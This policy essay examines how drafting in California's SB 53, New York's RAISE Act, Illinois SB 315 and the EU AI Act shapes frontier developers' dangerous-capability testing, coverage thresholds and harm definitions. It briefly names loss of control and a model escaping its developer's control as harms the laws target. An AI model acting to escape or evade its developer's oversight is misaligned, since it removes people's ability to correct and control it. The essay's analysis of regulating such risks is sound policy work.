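# How drafting choices in AI safety statutes shape what developers test for

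## From a statute's words to a company's test plan

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, and the European Union regulates the same companies through part of its AI Act. The laws deal with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control. No one can tell from a model's code whether it can do these things, so the developer has to test for them. The statutes leave most of the choice of tests to the developer, but they define a handful of terms, and a company that wants to comply has to work out from those terms which tests to run.

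An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some are sets of questions that a program marks. In red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. An uplift study is more like a clinical trial, comparing people who use the model with a control group. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a bioweapons study run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of how much the model helps.

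A frontier AI framework is the published document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's statute, lists ten topics that the framework must cover. These include the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies based on its assessments, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it runs internally. A large developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law. Developers also publish a transparency report with or before each new model, summarising the risk assessments and their results. They already published something similar, usually called a system card or model card, and such a document counts as the report under SB 53.

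The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |
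| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force | Duties for the most capable models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

The American laws closely resemble one another because New York and Illinois borrowed from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter predecessor of SB 53. New York then enacted a demanding law and softened it within months. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and that the amendment adopted much of California's text while dropping a ban on unreasonably risky releases and a yearly outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's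 definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, so wording drafted in California in 2025 will soon apply in three states. The Illinois act also requires the yearly outside audit that New York dropped, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) points out that Illinois is the first state to require one.

According to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to send a report to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market. In it, they must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta has, but they must then show another adequate way of complying with the AI Act.

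### One phrase, from the definition to the fine

A statute's wording affects a company's tests through several steps. A defined term determines what a duty covers, and the company meets the duty by writing a framework. The framework is based on a scenario of how harm could occur. Staff design evaluations around that scenario, and the results inform the company's release decision, a public report and, if the company has broken a rule, a penalty.

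SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or very large property losses in one of a few listed ways. One is by providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. The legislature did not define "expert-level". A hospital microbiologist and a veteran of a state weapons programme are both experts, but a model could match the microbiologist's expertise long before it matched the veteran's.

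SB 53 does not explicitly order companies to test for dangerous capabilities. It requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for those capabilities, and to summarise the assessments and their results in its report on each new model. METR, reading the matching clauses of the Illinois act, infers that the assessments are compulsory because the developer must disclose them and their outcomes. That seems right, though it establishes only that some assessment must take place. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this looseness as deliberate, with the state trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management, and empowering public bodies to verify what the companies claim.

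Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and describes it as its compliance document for that law and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, applies the framework, using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Neither threshold uses the statute's term "expert-level". Ordinary professional competence, perhaps the most natural reading of that term, falls somewhere between the basic training specified in CB-1 and the rare expertise specified in CB-2.

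Each threshold comes with a scenario that determines whom the testers recruit and what they ask of the model. Anthropic assumes a long project with many points of failure, so it tests whether the model can help someone complete a series of difficult steps and gives less weight to a single alarming answer.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with both expert grading and automated tests. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with a version of the model that lacked its usual safeguards, and graded its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means "expert-level, operationally specific guidance" and a 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median grade was 2. Two of the chemists found the help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave a 4. Some of the automated results were clearer. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the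 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten.

These scores do not settle the legal question, because the answer depends on what "expert-level" means. Two chemists have placed the model at the level of a competent specialist, but no grader has placed it among the best in the world. Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and run more evaluations with human participants.

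Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but acknowledged some uncertainty about both. It then released one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, runs behind classifiers, programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release.

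A system card of this kind can serve as the transparency report. A materially false or misleading statement in it about catastrophic risk breaks the law, unless the company made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Only California's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. A company can be penalised for a missing or deficient document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of its own framework, but not for what its model can do. Under SB 53, a developer could release a model capable of expert-level help with a weapon without penalty, provided it handled the finding as its framework prescribes and reported it accurately.

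ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement against a company that skips a step will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits partly answer this objection, because from 2028 an independent auditor will check each year whether the company followed its framework. As METR reads the requirement, though, the auditor checks procedure and need not judge whether the models are safe.

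### Who tests, what they test for and what a bad result costs

Wording acts on this process at three points, and a drafter who changes a phrase should know which of them it touches.

A statute's definition of a covered model determines who must test. New York's original act covered models made by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The March 2026 amendment removed those models, according to Cooley. A company whose only powerful model is a distilled one now has no duty under the act unless the model passes the computing threshold on its own. The amendment made all the biological tests in the statute's scheme optional for that company without changing the tests themselves.

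Wording also determines what a covered company looks for. "Expert-level" invites a comparison with specialists. Had California's drafters written "meaningful assistance to a person without training", the natural test would have been a trial on novices with an internet-only control group. The list of pathways also matters, and the EU Code's includes harmful manipulation while the American statutes' do not. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* shows a similar difference between the company's own documents. The compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and radiological and nuclear threats, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy do not. In the September system card, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored within the range of a harmful-manipulation threshold on a simulated influence campaign, which the company classed as inconclusive.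 The Code may well be why that threshold exists, although the overlap alone cannot prove it.

Statutes also set the consequences of a bad test result. New York's original act would have forbidden a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an alarming evaluation could have stopped a product. Fines would have reached up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act has no such ban and caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million. Illinois chose the same caps, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

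Fines probably cost a developer less than lost business does. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company's framework commits it to safeguards that turn customers away. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were catching harmless requests, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Blocking that many requests loses a company business, and the company's own staff produce the finding that triggers the blocks. Where the law prescribes no particular test, a developer can reduce this loss by setting a higher threshold or testing less thoroughly.

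### Policies older than the laws

The main reason to doubt that a statute's wording matters much is that companies were testing for these dangers before any legislature required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of a published safety policy to 2023, with a first pilot that September, and lists twelve companies that have since adopted one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, adds that 20 companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that those mirroring industry practice became law. A legislative finding in California's SB 53 describes such frameworks as an established practice among the major developers. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors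 already followed.

The biological example fits this account, because the scenario, and therefore the choice of whom to test, came from Anthropic's voluntary policy. In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic switched on stronger weapons safeguards for its most capable model. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop such weapons. The CB-1 threshold of 2026 describes the same kind of person.

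Other companies had more to change. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and the same finding in SB 53 notes that not all developers report consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the month before SB 53 took effect, found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and that their frameworks concentrated on set categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. A statute with a fixed list of pathways may entrench this existing habit.

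The law could also matter by keeping existing tests in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which remains voluntary, went through five versions between February and July 2026, and the company was free to drop any threshold in it. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argues that the law therefore stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition increases. Companies can still abandon a commitment if they publish the change and justify it. If this is how the law works, test plans from before and after 2026 may look similar, and the law's influence will show only when a company wants to drop a test.

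## Deciding which models and companies are covered

These duties apply only when a company has trained, or started to train, a model that the statute covers. The first step for companies in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is therefore to determine whether they are frontier developers, large frontier developers or neither.

A statute's definition of what it covers decides who has to test, but nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone has tested them. Drafters who want to cover only dangerous models therefore need a stand-in for danger that a company can measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, sorts the candidates into four kinds: facts about the developer, such as headcount or revenue; the resources used to make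 the model, including money and computing; the model's measured abilities; and its impact, such as the number of users. The report recommends starting from the purpose of the law and then asking how early a company can know the figure, how far people agree on measuring it, and whether an outsider can check it.

Legislators have mostly used computing and money, rather than a model's abilities or impact, to decide which models and companies a law covers. Measured abilities are closest to a safety law's purpose, but a developer learns them only after training, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust. Impact becomes known even later, and a company that gives away its model's weights may never know how many people use the model.

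### Compute, cost, spending and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and the three states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers budget for compute before training begins, so they know early whether they will cross the threshold. SB 53 relies on this by defining a frontier developer, in AGORA's copy, to include a person who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. Fairly authoritative counting methods exist, and the data centre's operator could in principle confirm the total.

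Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone to decide which models a law covers. Video and text models need very different amounts, better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and compute doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. They would use it as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. They also warn against laws that let each company decide whether it is covered, because that approach led to widespread non-compliance with an earlier New York rule on AI.

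The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined covered models by cost as well as compute. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Using the market price treats companies that own their chips the same as companies that rent them. A dollar figure also reassures start-ups and universities that the law is not aimed at them.

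SB 1047's two conditions, that training use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, would at first have covered nearly the same models. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the price of computing fell by 28 per cent, however, the same run would cost $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model even though it would be just as capable. The bill also raised its dollar amounts with inflation, which would have further increased the amount of computing a model could use without being covered.

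New York first tried to define covered companies by their total spending. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. The bill counted only the final training run of each model, not failed runs or experiments. By definition, a frontier model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million, so any company that had trained one already met the spending test. The test could therefore exclude only companies whose frontier models were cheaply made copies of other models.

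All three states now use a revenue threshold of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Accountants already produce this figure, and the threshold spares start-ups the cost of writing a framework. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. The states also require the compute test, which excludes huge firms that are only trying AI out, but a small firm with a powerful model can still fall below the revenue threshold.

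| Measure | Used in | When the company knows | Outside check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Before training | Needs data-centre records | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Training cost | SB 1047, alongside compute | Before training, at an assumed price | Needs compute and price | Covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper |
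| Total compute spending | First RAISE Act | After each final run | Needs company accounts | Leaves out experiments and failed runs |
| Revenue | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | At the end of the year | Company accounts | Misses rich laboratories with few sales |

### Counting one model's compute

For most language models, training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A parameter is a number that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts these active parameters rather than the total.

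Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. The developer must therefore notify the Commission and take on the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluations, but it has no duties in California for this model. On the price assumptions above, the run cost about $50 million, so it would have fallen below both the compute and cost thresholds in SB 1047.

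Suppose the developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. SB 53 counts the computing used for this, as well as for fine-tuning and other material modifications. The developer needs another 6.4 × 10^25 operations to reach 10^26. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so each token takes 3.2 × 10^12 operations in total. The model reaches 10^26 after about 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the next batch of training makes it a frontier model.

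If the company counts only the learning, the same 20 trillion tokens add 4.8 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 8.4 × 10^25, and the model stays outside the law. SB 53 refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that includes generating the attempts the model learns from. It probably does, since there is no reinforcement learning without them, but a company near the threshold has a reason to prefer the narrower count. The recitals of the EU's AI Act settle a similar question by including the generation of synthetic data in the total. A drafter could do the same for attempts in half a sentence, and this model's developer would then have to report any assessment of catastrophic risk.

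Because training compute is counted cumulatively, a model can cross the threshold after its release. A company might release a version trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, keep training it, and pass the threshold with an update some months later. The update would be the first version that needs a transparency report, although customers may hardly notice the difference.

### Training on top of someone else's model

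Many companies take a model that another developer has published and train it further. Legislators have to decide when such a company becomes responsible for the resulting model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the model above, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so a start-up that adds 1.5 × 10^25 becomes a provider with its own duties for systemic risk, while one that adds 10^25 does not. If the start-up cannot find out or estimate the training compute of a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold instead.

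A proportional rule leaves more room to modify the largest models. If the original model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a newcomer could add 1.6 × 10^26, well over California's threshold, without becoming a provider. The amount of compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Removing a published model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of its original training compute, so no threshold of this kind will make the person who does it responsible for testing. If anyone is to test how easily the safeguards can be removed, it has to be the original developer.

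SB 1047 set fixed thresholds for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. At the prices assumed above, that many operations cost about $42 million, so the $10 million condition would have excluded nobody until the price of computing fell by about three-quarters.

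Below that threshold, SB 1047 meant to keep the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", but the drafters seem to have made a mistake. The definition includes copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, the sort most likely to have lost its safeguards. The developer's duty to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk depended on this definition. Another clause might have reduced the effect of the gap, because it required the developer to describe how its tests dealt with modifications after training, including the removal of safeguards.

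SB 53 is more lenient towards companies that modify existing models. Its definition of a frontier model includes computing from the original training run, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that adds 10^24 operations to a model someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 is not a frontier developer.

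Latham & Watkins describe the thresholds in the three state laws as "materially identical". The numbers are, but the Illinois General Assembly shortened the definition of a frontier developer to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications count computing power from the original training run, and the definition omits California's wording about how much computing power the person has used. A regulator could therefore argue that a bank with large revenues becomes a large frontier developer by fine-tuning a big published model, and so needs a framework and a yearly audit. The legislature probably did not intend this result, and a court might well reject the argument, but California's longer wording avoids it.

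### Rich laboratories, distilled models and cheap ones

A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly explains that such a developer only has to publish a high-level transparency report, which covers such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The laboratory does not need a framework or have to disclose any assessment of catastrophic risk. If it keeps the model to itself, it does not have to publish even the transparency report, because that duty arises when a developer makes a model available to others.

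A frontier laboratory with too little revenue to count as a large developer must still report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But all three states reserve their civil penalties for large frontier developers, so the revenue test determines both who must write a framework and who can be fined. The affiliate rule covers a laboratory that a large company controls, but not one in which large companies hold only minority stakes. The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered a low-revenue laboratory if it had spent more than $100 million on computing. When New York replaced the spending test with a revenue test, it freed such laboratories from the framework requirement and from fines, although they can afford extensive testing and have no customers to ask for it.

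The previous-year rule creates a similar gap for fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue rises from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Universities are a smaller exception. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that New York exempts their academic research and California does not.

The first RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million. Using a large model's answers to train a smaller one with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations and cost almost exactly $5 million at $2 a chip-hour, so a small change in the assumed price would have determined whether the law applied. The definition also required "supervised" learning and a student model smaller than its teacher, so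 a company might have avoided coverage by using reinforcement learning or by training a student of the same size.

The clause also covered fewer companies than it appears to, because the duties applied only to large developers. A newcomer that distilled a single model for $6 million was far below the $100 million spending threshold. The clause mainly affected the smaller models of companies that already made large ones, and any company that had spent over $100 million on distilled models alone.

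The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops an express rule on distillation and copies California's definition of a frontier model. Because the legislature deleted that rule and distillation normally trains a separate set of weights, a distilled model is harder to classify as a "material modification" of its teacher, though one could still argue that it is. A developer may therefore test the large model thoroughly, release a distilled model below 10^26 operations with similar abilities, and have no duty under the act to test the distilled model for catastrophic risk.

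Some models fall below the compute thresholds because they were trained efficiently. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, released in December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 per cent of California's. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Singer and Phillips-Robins expect more dangerous models to fall below the threshold as algorithms improve.

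The EU's act addresses this by making its 10^25 figure only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results, the size of the training data and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The state laws have no equivalent provisions, which makes them more predictable but more likely to become outdated.

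Another option is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier models and systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under this definition, a model that performed well enough would be covered even if it cost little to train. But the developer would have to measure performance before knowing whether the law applied, and the answer would depend on what its competitors had released. This definition works for an auditor choosing clients, but it would be awkward as the only trigger for a legal duty that begins before release.

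None of these totals includes the computing a model uses at run time. A developer can let a model write a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, or run a thousand copies and keep the best result. Either can raise performance a good deal without adding to the training count. Bommasani and colleagues list this shift from training to run time among the reasons to doubt compute thresholds.

The first RAISE Act did not count run-time computing towards coverage either, but it required covered companies to consider in their testing procedure whether running the model "with increased computational resources" would increase the risk of critical harm. A developer probably could not have met that requirement by testing the model only at its ordinary settings. The amended act omits the phrase, so each company now chooses how much computing to give a model during evaluations.

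### Has any model crossed 10^26?

Two Washington think tanks disagreed about whether any model had passed the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2025, reported outside estimates that a few had, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asserted that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

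Carnegie was almost certainly right. If the threshold had been even two orders of magnitude above current practice, the largest training runs of 2025 would have used about 10^24 operations. That is less than DeepSeek's V3 used and far less than the usual estimate for GPT-4 in 2023, about 2 × 10^25. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim plot estimates by the research group Epoch AI against California's threshold, with GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 among the largest models. Epoch has estimated that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. Brookings also counted five to eight companies as subject to the law, which is hard to reconcile with its first claim, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training or starting to train a frontier model.

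On the assumptions used above, 100,000 H100 chips need about a month to perform 10^26 operations, and xAI opened a cluster of that size in 2024. As of December 2026, the leading companies have more than enough computing power to reach the threshold. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training, so figures for particular models remain outsiders' estimates. Anthropic applies its SB 53 compliance framework to its current models, which suggests that it regards them as covered, although a company could also do this voluntarily.

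Two respected institutions could not agree on whether the central definition of a new law applied to anything, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify training compute. SB 53 does not make this easier, because it does not list training compute among the contents of a transparency report. The EU requires developers to record it in technical documentation that the AI Office can request.

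### Designing to the threshold

Brookings also reports a worry that companies will train models with just under 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. American export controls on chips show that the worry is reasonable.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. The A800 and H800 were both legal to export, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

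The department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange condition, so that high processing performance alone was enough for a chip to be covered, and added a measure of performance per area of silicon, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by making smaller chips. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400, one of the rule's lower limits, and had fast memory that made it useful for running models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

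The 2022 rule failed because it covered only chips that met both of its conditions, and one condition was easy to avoid. Nvidia could slow the connection between chips and keep most of what its customers were paying for. Drafters of an AI threshold can likewise ask how a company could most easily get below it and how much capability the company would lose. Cutting a training run from 2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 would probably reduce a model's performance substantially. Distilling a large model, leaving the compute used to generate attempts out of the reinforcement learning count, or moving computation from training to run time would reduce it much less. A revenue threshold is harder to avoid because a company would have to give up income, and the affiliate rule prevents it from getting below the threshold by putting the laboratory in a subsidiary.

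No AI developer is publicly known to have sized a model to avoid a legal threshold. The leading companies in the United States have little reason to do so. They already publish most of what SB 53 requires, and a fine of at most $1 million is far less than the sales they would lose with a worse model. The EU's duties are heavier, but its threshold is too low for a company to stay under it and still compete at the frontier with today's methods. The incentive is probably strongest for second-rank developers whose models would fall close to a threshold anyway.

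It would be hard to detect a developer's decision to keep a model's training compute below a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to better returns from improving a model after its initial training. An outsider who saw only the compute totals could not have distinguished this from an attempt to stay below a threshold. Requiring developers to report the compute of models within, say, a factor of three of the threshold would at least show whether models were clustering just below it.

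### Who may change the number

A fixed figure ages quickly in this field, and legislatures are slow. Drafters have given the power to change it to different bodies.

| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Set new compute figures by regulation |
| SB 53 | Legislature | Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
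| RAISE Act, as amended | Legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services recommends changes from 2028 and makes implementing rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature | Emergency management agency recommends changes from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Commission can also designate individual models |

Under SB 1047, the agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. It could have lowered the compute threshold to cover efficient models, but only those that still cost more than $100 million to train. The small companies that opposed the bill would therefore have had a guarantee that no regulator could remove, and the most efficient models would have remained uncovered.

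New York's direct rulemaking authority, which Gluck contrasts with California's recommendations, may not extend to changing the definition. The amended act authorises rules "to implement" its provisions but gives the office no express power over the definition. A court would probably not let the office replace 10^26 with another number. The office could more plausibly issue a rule on how to count computing, for example by specifying that the count for reinforcement learning includes the computing used to generate attempts. For models near the threshold, such a rule could matter as much as a new number.

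The choice between having a legislature or an agency update the threshold is partly about speed. The Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. California must pass a new statute, which invites lobbying. Companies that plan training runs a year ahead may prefer the slower process, as may anyone who fears that an agency will yield to industry pressure out of public view. Bommasani and colleagues want a mechanism that can replace the measure itself as well as adjust the number. None of the state laws gives an agency that power, and legislators face the same choice in the bills pending in late 2026.

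A law meant for the frontier should raise its computing threshold as the leading companies use more computing, or it will gradually cover ordinary companies. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing every year, so a law meant for dangerous models should lower its threshold. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", and to favour criteria that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. If the department follows that instruction, it will tend to recommend higher thresholds, and a model that was dangerous enough to need testing in 2026 could fall outside the law a few years later even though it is just as dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that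 further legislation may then be necessary.

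## Defining the harm the law is about

Once a company knows that a law covers its model, it must work out which harms to test for. The statutes define the harm by its size, how it comes about and how much the model contributes to it. Legislators in California and New York rewrote these definitions several times between 2024 and 2026, and committee papers record their reasons for many of the changes.

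### From hazardous capability to catastrophic risk

The March version of SB 1047 defined harm by what a model could do. Its central term was "hazardous capability", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). A model had such a capability if people could use it to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The listed harms were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons causing mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million; and conduct by an autonomous model that did as much damage and would be a crime if a human did it. The definition also covered other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model, so a developer would have had to test modified copies as well as the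 version it planned to release.

In June 2024 an Assembly committee made "critical harm" the bill's central term. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains that the bill had been switching between that term and another, one of which was defined only by reference to the other. The final text kept the $500 million figure and the catch-all but never specified how many deaths amount to mass casualties.

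The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm counted only if it came about through weapons or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own.

SB 53 changed considerably in its last months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written in July, describes a draft that set the harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and listed "dangerous capabilities" separately. By September the legislature had made the capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than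 50, which broadened the bill.

New York then adopted California's definition through Senate bill *S. 8828*. The amendment softened the act's duties but broadened its definition of harm by roughly halving the casualty threshold and adding loss of control as a route to that harm.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as the risk of a "significant impact" on the European market, through either a model's reach or harm to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It sets no figure for that impact. The Code of Practice names four risks that developers must always assess, which METR lists as weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code also calls on developers to look for others.

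Every version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They differ on most other points.

| Version | Size of harm | Which cyberattacks count | Harm spread over several events | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Mass casualties or $500 million | Those on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | A series of cyberattacks counts | Crimes by a model under limited oversight; comparable grave harms |
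| First RAISE Act | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Those that are crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention | No express limit | Other crimes by such a model |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Those that a model conducts or assists | Counts if part of one scheme or course of conduct | Serious crimes with limited human intervention; loss of control |
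| SB 53 as enacted, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Those that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight | Does not count | Four crimes without such oversight; loss of control |
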